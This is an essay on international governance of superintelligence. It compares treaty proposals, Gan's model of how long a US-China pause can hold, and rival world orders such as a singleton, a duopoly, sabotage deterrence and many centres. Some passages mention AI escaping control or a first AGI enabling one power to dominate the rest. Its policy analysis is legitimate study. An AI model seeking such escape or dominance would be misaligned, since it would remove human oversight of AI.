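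Even then, better algorithms could make up for missing chips. Suppose an outsider has 1 per cent of the computing power that the coalition's leading developer used before it stopped. If the outsider's researchers cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, they would reach the level at which that developer stopped in a little over four years. At half that pace, they would need more than eight. The slower pace seems more likely, because the faster one is the historical rate for a worldwide industry with plenty of chips to experiment on. One commenter on Plan A estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing.

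MIRI's claim therefore holds for a limited time, provided that all the chip-rich countries are in the coalition. If the coalition has to last for decades, as the drafters think it may, it would have to be ready to use force against outsiders.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) tries to explain why rivals would accept such a burden. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or China's Communists and Nationalists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that ordinary deterrence would fail because some governments or companies will believe they can win the race to superintelligence and control the result. The coalition would therefore have to make superintelligence impossible to build.

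The comparison shows that cooperation is possible despite deep mistrust. But Persia and Japan were already attacking, whereas governments still disagree about whether superintelligence would be an enemy. MIRI itself imagines that one of the two powers is fairly confident of the danger and the other is only worried. Sparta also could not have gained what it wanted by becoming Persia, whereas a member of an AI coalition may hope to gain the technology that the coalition forbids.

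### Plan A

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project sets out its recommendation as a story about the years to 2040. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without an agreement, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They let AI improve slowly until 2035, when it matches the best human experts, and then pause until 2040. In Gan's summary of the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

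Plan A estimates that 98.5 per cent of chips can be found, which would leave 150,000 unaccounted for in every ten million. The declared chips would outnumber the hidden ones by more than 65 to 1, so a country that discovered a secret project could overwhelm it, given enough warning. MIRI, however, argues that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, and 150,000 would be far more than it would accept. Its agreement must stop anyone from ever building superintelligence, while Plan A relies more on being able to respond.

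The two plans also treat research differently. Plan A slows the improvement of algorithms but requires researchers to publish their ideas. Publication makes it harder for either government to get ahead in secret and lets outsiders judge whether a new system is safe. One critic would rather restrict research to people with security clearance and permanently station Chinese researchers in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that if only the two governments knew how to build superintelligence cheaply, each could do so without the other noticing. The agreement would then survive only if both feared the technology too much to use it even when they could get away with it.

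Other states have only a small part in Plan A. This is a serious gap because the plan lasts eleven years, and the MIRI drafters estimate that a third country would catch up with two paused leaders in a couple of years. Published research would help it do so. The United States and China could control chips to prevent that country from catching up, but they would then need many of the same partners as MIRI's coalition.

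One commenter says the writers expect the treaty to collapse eventually, so they want to slow AI only in ways that let safety research get ahead. The scenario describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which aims for a delay of more than 25 years. One of the writers told a critic that Plan S might be even better than Plan A.

### A deadline for answering a secret advance

Any pause between rivals depends on each having time to respond if the other cheats. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how that time runs out. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader, and several of the figures come from the AI Futures Project.

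The follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes about a tenth of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, a follower that started six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to learn as the gap narrows and must cover the last stretch mainly through its own slower research. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month and u is the ratio of learning to own research when the leader halts. If learning contributes four times as much as the follower's own research at that point, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

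If both countries halt AI development but keep installing chips, the leader's lead looks unchanged, but the longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond if the follower secretly resumes work. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that resumed on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

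Whether the follower is tempted to cheat depends on the payoffs. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country breaks the pause and the other does not respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it resumes work and both get 1. Compared with continuing to pause, the follower therefore gains 0.7 by cheating if it is not caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is, so a 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

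Inspectors must have a 32 per cent chance of discovering a secret project within the response window. If they discover such projects at an average rate of m a month, their chance of discovering one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so m times w must be about 0.383. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 times m. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, the amount it gains from a pause compared with a race, so m cannot exceed 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to this length at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

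The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
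| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable. Each country then has less to gain by cheating and is willing to pay more for inspections. A follower still six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could at least begin an agreement.

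### How far to trust the example

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and writes that there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much countries value survival and control of AI. The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Even where cooperation can hold, each country may race if it expects the other to.

If a potential cheat calculates as Gan assumes, a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. A cheat that tried anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To limit its chance of success to 10 per cent, governments would need about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times as much as either would pay for.

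The example also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. On Gan's figures, a leader that waited out the full three-year pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead before the leader built such AI, for instance in a war.

Fear of AI can weaken the agreement. The AI Futures Project's figures imply an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. A government that believed this would rather fall behind than resume the race, so its rival could break the agreement without fearing a response. Once both had done six months of safety research, racing would be less dangerous and the threat to resume it would become believable. Under these figures, cooperation holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

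Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation holds in the main example. Plan A could narrow this gap by limiting the growth of computing power. As commenters describe the plan, it holds back algorithms while countries build many more data centres, and the extra chips shorten the response window in Gan's model. If computing power stopped growing, that window would stop shrinking. One commenter would instead heavily restrict the supply of chips while algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. MIRI's draft allows the council to cap yearly chip production to prevent a rapid breakout.

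### Adding a third country

Gan models only two countries. A third country that stayed outside the agreement would keep advancing while the other two paused. As it approached the frontier, the two would have to resume work or stop the third country by force, even if neither had cheated. The third country's presence would also make the pause less attractive from the start, because each of the two would expect to face a stronger competitor in any later race.

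A third country that joined the agreement would have to inspect the others and accept inspection itself. If each of the three monitored the other two at its own expense, its monitoring costs would roughly double, and in Gan's example a doubled cost prevents cooperation from starting. If all three trusted a joint inspectorate, they would split the cost of monitoring three countries, so each would pay about the same as before. Fragmentation does similar damage in the ten-state example, but there the members lose common penalties instead of common inspection. MIRI's draft has a joint inspectorate but gives only the United States and China all of its information, which leaves any other member dependent on them.

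Responding to cheating would also be harder. If one of three members cheated and a second resumed development in response, the third would feel threatened and would probably resume too. The second might therefore let a small breach pass to avoid a general race. But a race among three may be more dangerous than one between two, in which case each member would value the pause more and might pay for better inspections. It is hard to say which effect would be larger without knowing how close the third country was to the other two.

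### When inspection is itself a threat

Verification makes an agreement more stable if members can act on what they learn. It removes the reward for cheating, and a government confident of discovering a rival's cheating in time has less reason to break the agreement first out of fear. In 1989, American officials preparing for START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having a countermeasure ready in time.

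The third task becomes harder during an AI pause. Gan gives the case of a follower that cheats a year into the pause and needs 8.6 months to catch up. Inspectors who take ten months to discover the cheating would be too late, though they would have been in time at the start of the pause, when the follower needed 12 months. The agreement would need either a detection standard that became stricter over time or an earlier end to the pause.

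The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help a rival attack. If no level of openness can prove compliance without also helping an attacker, two governments that both prefer fewer weapons may still fail to agree.

This argument applies well to AI chips. Under MIRI's draft, each government would give its rival's inspectors a register of its chip clusters, including their locations and how the chips are connected. MIRI counts it as an advantage that chips gathered in a few places are easier to disable if a member cheats, but this would also make the chips of a member that had not cheated easier to disable. Inspectors who check training code could also learn valuable methods, and the data centres they inspect may also serve armies and intelligence agencies.

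Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out this loss of security. At the start of the pause in his example, each country's payoff is 1.64 after subtracting the resources used for inspections, compared with 1 from racing. A country would refuse to sign if it thought that exposing its data centres would lower its payoff by more than 0.64. By month 18 the margin is only 0.04, so almost any worry about spying would end the agreement.

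To reduce the danger that inspections would expose secrets, the drafters would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices, and would let sensitive sites rely more on automatic checks and admit fewer foreigners. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of those sensitive sites. Chips that could securely report their own use would help, because inspectors would not have to enter the building. The drafters cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to withstand tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and said in late 2025 that they knew of no significant progress. An agreement signed before such chips exist would need each country to admit the other's inspectors to its data centres.

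## What rival views imply about international order

The plans for a US-China pause depend on the two rivals' ability to restrain themselves and everyone else. Writers who doubt they can do this, or who dislike what it would require, favour other arrangements of world power. Each of the six views below combines a forecast about whether restraint can last with a recommendation. A person can accept one without the other, for example by expecting a single authority to end up ruling the world but wanting to prevent it.

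| Proposed order | Forecast about restraint | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A single authority | Separate states will fail to hold back the worst technologies | Create a body that can compel them |
| Joint management by two powers | Two rivals can agree if both feel in danger | Limit their own AI and keep it from others |
| A club of democracies | Friends can restrict supplies, and rivals bargain best from behind | Widen the lead, then negotiate |
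| Mutual threats of sabotage | Promises will fail, but fear of attack may work | Make the threats clear and limited |
| Middle powers acting together | The leaders will not stop unless others press them | Withhold supplies, or build a rival system |
| Many competing centres | Restraint will fail, or will cost too much freedom | Spread the technology and strengthen defences |

### A single authority

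The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world with one decision-making body at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. That body might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Any of these could end an arms race that independent powers might be unable to stop.

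In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world becomes far better at policing and governing itself. The remedy depends on who might use the technology to cause harm. If anyone could make a city-destroying weapon at home, and one person in a million wanted to, there would be about 8,000 such people, and states would have to watch nearly everyone to stop them. Bostrom imagines a compulsory necklace with cameras and microphones monitored by AI, and calculates that at $140 a person per year it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. If a weapon instead gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, watching citizens does little good, and only an authority above the states could reliably prevent an attack.

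Bostrom's best evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the danger by scrapping most of their warheads, but in several decades they achieved only limited disarmament. He also doubts that states could wait for a clear warning, because new institutions take years to build and a black ball might leave only days to act.

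He does not recommend world government. His 2019 paper explicitly leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and his 2005 view that a singleton will probably form one day is only a forecast.

The main danger of world government is a tyranny that never ends. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a passage reprinted by Econlib (2008), put the chance at 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He warned that people who turn to world government to avert other catastrophes could bring this one about. As 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains his reasoning, past totalitarian regimes lost wars to foreign powers, or softened after a leader died and the successors could see that freer countries were doing better. A world regime would face no foreign armies, and its subjects would have no freer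 country to compare it with.

Bostrom replies that a singleton could allow great variety beneath it, and that the authority he has in mind need only handle problems that would devastate civilisation if mishandled. But a body that can enter any laboratory and overrule any army could easily do more. Legal limits on it would last only if someone else kept enough power to enforce them.

Governments discussed an authority of this kind after Hiroshima. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, a 2008 essay, dates the idea's decline to late 1946, when the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic weapons, failed. The plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

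A singleton could also form without anyone agreeing to it. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) describe how this might happen in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a note for the research organisation Forethought. Suppose a project is the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. If that AI quickly designed a superintelligence, whoever controlled the project might be able to disarm every rival before any could respond. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative, but think it is likely enough to affect who should run the project.

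They would prefer several democracies to share control under a temporary agreement. In their simplified example, each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders had to conspire, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This assumes the leaders' ambitions are unrelated, but a single war or crisis could tempt several of them at once.

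### Two powers in charge

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wants the United States and China to remain separate but stop racing each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, June 2026), he urged them to "use their duopoly on advanced AI to create a non-proliferation regime". The regime would cover models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system that runs firewalls.

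Ferguson argues that the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits during the Cold War until it had caught up, but that China has reason to talk while it is behind, because the United States might use its lead to launch a crippling cyberattack. Without assurance against such an attack, China may act first against Taiwan, perhaps merely by claiming the right to collect customs duties there and daring the United States to object. He expects this crisis much sooner than most experts do.

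He thinks the United States needs détente too. Since 2024 it has spent more on interest on its debt than on defence, so it can hardly afford an arms race. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 despite overwhelming American military superiority.

Ferguson's own comparison with the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 suggests a less hopeful outcome. The Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable, and it responded by rejecting the Baruch Plan and building a bomb. A weaker power that feels threatened has reason to negotiate, but also to speed up its own program. Since Ferguson wrote, the United States and China have agreed to talk and to report incidents, but not to any limit on what they build.

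Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a narrower form of joint management in a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors checking an ordinary arms treaty would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance through special hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to large markets. Rivals would enforce the arrangement together while continuing to compete, much as the superpowers colluded over nuclear weapons.

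Every other state would have to follow rules made by two governments that kept the technology for themselves. Excluded states could recruit researchers, buy chips through intermediaries or run any model that leaked, and resentment would give them a reason to help one another. Supporters can answer that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was unequal too, yet most states accepted it because it made them safer and promised them civil technology. They can add that two governments can reach a decision sooner than 190 can.

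This answer is more convincing for chip factories than for finished models, which anyone can copy. Ferguson reports Anthropic's estimate that other developers would match Mythos within six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. To preserve their duopoly, the two governments would have to stop their own companies from releasing advanced models. Ferguson accepts this and wants a binding agreement among the companies to stop selling ever more powerful models to the public.

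### A lead for the democracies

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies should first get much further ahead. It expects AI to transform economies and armies by 2028. Anthropic thinks the lead could reach 12 to 24 months if Washington stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese companies' access to rented computing and prevents them from training on the outputs of American models. Otherwise, Chinese models stay only months behind, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

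The argument depends on the lead in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. A larger lead would also attract partners, whose markets and support for common rules would increase it further.

Anthropic says that a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because companies with a rival just behind them skip tests. It points out that only three of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also expects Beijing to negotiate more seriously if it is behind. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its competitors, and a lead improves safety only if the leaders use it to be more cautious. The voluntary pauses of 2026 lasted weeks.

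Anthropic and Ferguson both think that China would negotiate from weakness, but they disagree about what a bigger American lead would do. Anthropic says it would deter aggression, while Ferguson fears it would provoke a move against Taiwan. Much depends on what Beijing thinks Washington would do with the advantage. A promise not to exploit it would help, but a larger lead would leave China less able to respond if Washington broke that promise.

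Amodei made a related proposal in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which democracies would coordinate their rules, share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute replied that month in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). He objects that the dangers Amodei describes, such as a disease designed with AI or an AI system out of control, would harm members and outsiders alike. He adds that the coalition could not inspect countries that had not joined, and that those countries would have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. He points out that the nuclear treaty and its inspectors dealt with rivals as well as friends.

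Ryan recommends a United Nations process on inspecting frontier AI, in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber attack would play a central role in setting standards. A body with broader membership than any one coalition would hold the power to restrict dangerous systems.

The main objection to such universal schemes, made by MacAskill and Hadshar, is that the United States would have to surrender a great deal of power, so pressing for a global body might end with it building AGI alone. They also worry about what a world majority would choose. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strongman or the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries likely to join a democratic project.

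Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that nine democracies found a joint project and ban frontier training anywhere else on their territory. Other countries would not control the project, but those that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to its AI, part of its equity and a promise that no one would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI products. China could join, but not as a founder.

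The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. On those questions, only one leader would have to turn autocratic, so the reassuring figure of 0.16 per cent does not apply. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

Ryan's point about inspection still holds, because paying outsiders to stop does not show that they have stopped. His wider institution would also struggle with inspection. He concedes that biological and cyber threats have always been difficult to inspect, and recalls that in 2001 the United States abandoned talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade.

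### Sabotage instead of treaties

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of restraint that needs no agreement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival would attack the project before it was finished. The rival might first secretly corrupt the AI's training and, if that failed, destroy the data centre. Because each state knows this, none should try for dominance.

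*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it, and it recommends making those threats less likely to cause a war. Governments would say in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid needless sabotage. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on these threats rather than on an agreement, so it could work between governments that trust each other too little to sign one.

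Critics of MAIM doubt that a government would know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than the proposal suggests. Radar can detect a missile launch, but an AI project might advance suddenly because of an idea it keeps secret. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that nobody has defined a clear limit that others could monitor, and that sabotage might fail to stop a determined project.

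A rival's mistaken judgments could be as dangerous as its ignorance. Suppose a government assesses 20 harmless foreign training runs a year, with an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If covert sabotage seems easy, the government may act on the alarm, and the victim will have to guess who did it. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that any threat to retaliate is weaker when a secret attacker is hard to identify.

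According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM also requires projects to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. As companies protect their models better against theft, they also make them harder to sabotage.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that threats of sabotage work only if the important governments already believe in them, and finds that they raise the risk of escalation, as does an unrestrained race. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM on similar grounds, arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If they are right, governments can choose only whether to prepare for sabotage.

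James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, questions whether the leader would become dominant. In the same collection as Mueller, he argues that AGI will not enable a state to destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or to stop those that survive. A nuclear power that believed this could tolerate a rival's lead. Mueller replies that leaders' beliefs matter more than the truth. MAIM therefore works only if leaders fear a rival's AI enough to make their threats believable, without being so afraid that they attack on a rumour.

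### Middle powers

Countries such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain have no AI companies to match the American leaders, but several of them make equipment that those leaders need. Some hope these countries could use this to restrain the United States and China. Forethought says that if the United States tried to build AGI alone, they could threaten to withhold lithography machines or chips, supply China instead, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. It suggests that they form a coalition first and negotiate as a group. Forethought wants them to win a share of control, but they could make the same threats to demand a halt.

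Another hope is that they could build frontier AI themselves. Forethought calls this an "Airbus for AGI", after the aircraft maker that European governments backed to compete with Boeing. They would then not have to depend on systems that Washington or Beijing could switch off.

These strategies conflict. A group that wants the leaders to stop must convince them that nobody else will take their place, but its own frontier project would be ready to take it. A third developer would also make a pause between the United States and China harder to keep. The group would need American chip designs and Taiwanese factories for its project, so it could not easily start a supply war with the countries that provide them.

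Middle powers might start a project purely as a bargaining chip and promise to close it once the leading powers accepted limits. The threat would be useful only if they could carry it out. By then, the project would have investors, staff and ministers who wanted to keep it.

Withholding supplies would also be expensive. ASML would lose most of its customers if it stopped selling both to China and to factories that serve American companies. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was near and expected to lose all power to whoever built it. A less credible threat can also be enough when the demand is modest, as it is in Forethought's plan, which leaves the United States in charge of most decisions.

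Washington could break up such a coalition by offering its members separate deals. Japan, South Korea and Germany rely on American troops, and the chip rule of November 2026 already gave America's partners different terms. Members can best protect the coalition by agreeing on common demands before a crisis and asking for something that gives the group lasting influence. Forethought suggests placing half of the joint project's data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding member a switch that can shut the centres down.

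The landmine ban is a weak precedent because most of its members gave up little, whereas a coalition to restrain a valuable technology would have to make stronger states give up something they badly want.

### Many centres

People support open competition for different reasons. Some expect restraint to fail and would rather prepare for that than rely on a treaty. Others think restraint might succeed but fear whoever would enforce it.

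Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues for a faster and more open race to AGI. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which no government knows how far its rivals have got, and that such a race would shorten this period and make everyone's progress clearer. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that competition is already making companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and competitors have good reasons to keep secrets.

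The fear of concentrated power is not new. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving abroad. A divided world let Galileo find a publisher in Leiden when the Inquisition had banned his work. One reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's note wanted global governance that could survive as many simultaneous failures as possible. Another suggested training AI on many small computers with many owners, so that no government or company could control it.

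Whether a world with many centres of power is safer depends on how many of them must fail before the harm occurs. Suppose there are four centres, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of having a reckless or malevolent leader. If a worldwide tyranny requires all four to have such leaders, the chance of that is 0.16 per cent. If a single such leader could release a disease that kills billions, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one centre has one, which is 59 per cent. Adding centres lowers the first figure and raises the second. People who most fear tyranny and people who most fear a catastrophe that any one centre could cause can therefore agree on these probabilities and still disagree about whether there should be more centres.

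Defenders of open competition reply that protection spreads along with the danger. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without a central authority. Computer security provides some evidence for this. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ferguson cites the opposite concern, that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must repair them all. Still, a software repair can reach millions of machines in days, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to test and manufacture, so the case for many centres is weaker for biology.

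Open competition among many centres could also end with one of them ruling the rest, if MacAskill and Hadshar are right about what the first AGI could do. Supporters of many centres have to assume that progress will be gradual enough for others to catch up with the leader.

### Does cooperation need a dominant state?

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger attributed the severity of the 1930s slump partly to the lack of a leader. Britain could no longer keep markets open and lend in a crisis, and the United States was unwilling to. Other scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international cooperation depends on one dominant state to bear the burden and enforce the rules. A large state has more reason to do this because it receives more of the benefit. In the ten-state example, a state that restrains itself gives up 10, and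 each state gains 3. A state four times as large might gain 12 from its own restraint, more than the 10 it gives up, so it would restrain itself even if no other state did.

Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that although American dominance had helped to create the economic institutions set up after 1945, they did not need it to survive. The United States was relatively weaker by the 1970s, yet much of the cooperation continued. Institutions let members see what the others are doing, make each new bargain easier to reach, and damage the reputation of states that break their word. Members have reason to keep even a flawed institution because a replacement would be difficult to build. Keohane's cases were mainly rich market economies with many interests in common, and he did not claim that his argument held for all states.

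A few large powers might even manage to cooperate without a leader at the start. *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that each power would know the arrangement would probably collapse if it didn't do its share, leaving nothing to free-ride on. The post concedes that governments may honestly disagree about whether there is a problem. Washington and Beijing are in roughly that position over superintelligence.

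Intelsat, the international satellite organisation on which Forethought models its AGI project, fits Keohane's account well. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how the United States promoted a shared system in the early 1960s to gain prestige over the Soviet Union and keep the telephone company AT&T from monopolising satellites. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped each member's share at 40 per cent, and the organisation continued to operate.

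Keohane's argument is a reason for the United States to build AI institutions while it still has a lead to bargain with, which Amodei estimates at only six to twelve months. But the argument assumes that states will deal with one another for a long time, so that a state that cheats loses more in future bargains than it gains today. A government that expects a single breakout to give it permanent control has no reason to worry about future bargains. Reputation might therefore sustain rules on chip sales, safety tests and incident reports for decades, but a ban on superintelligence would still depend on catching violators in time.
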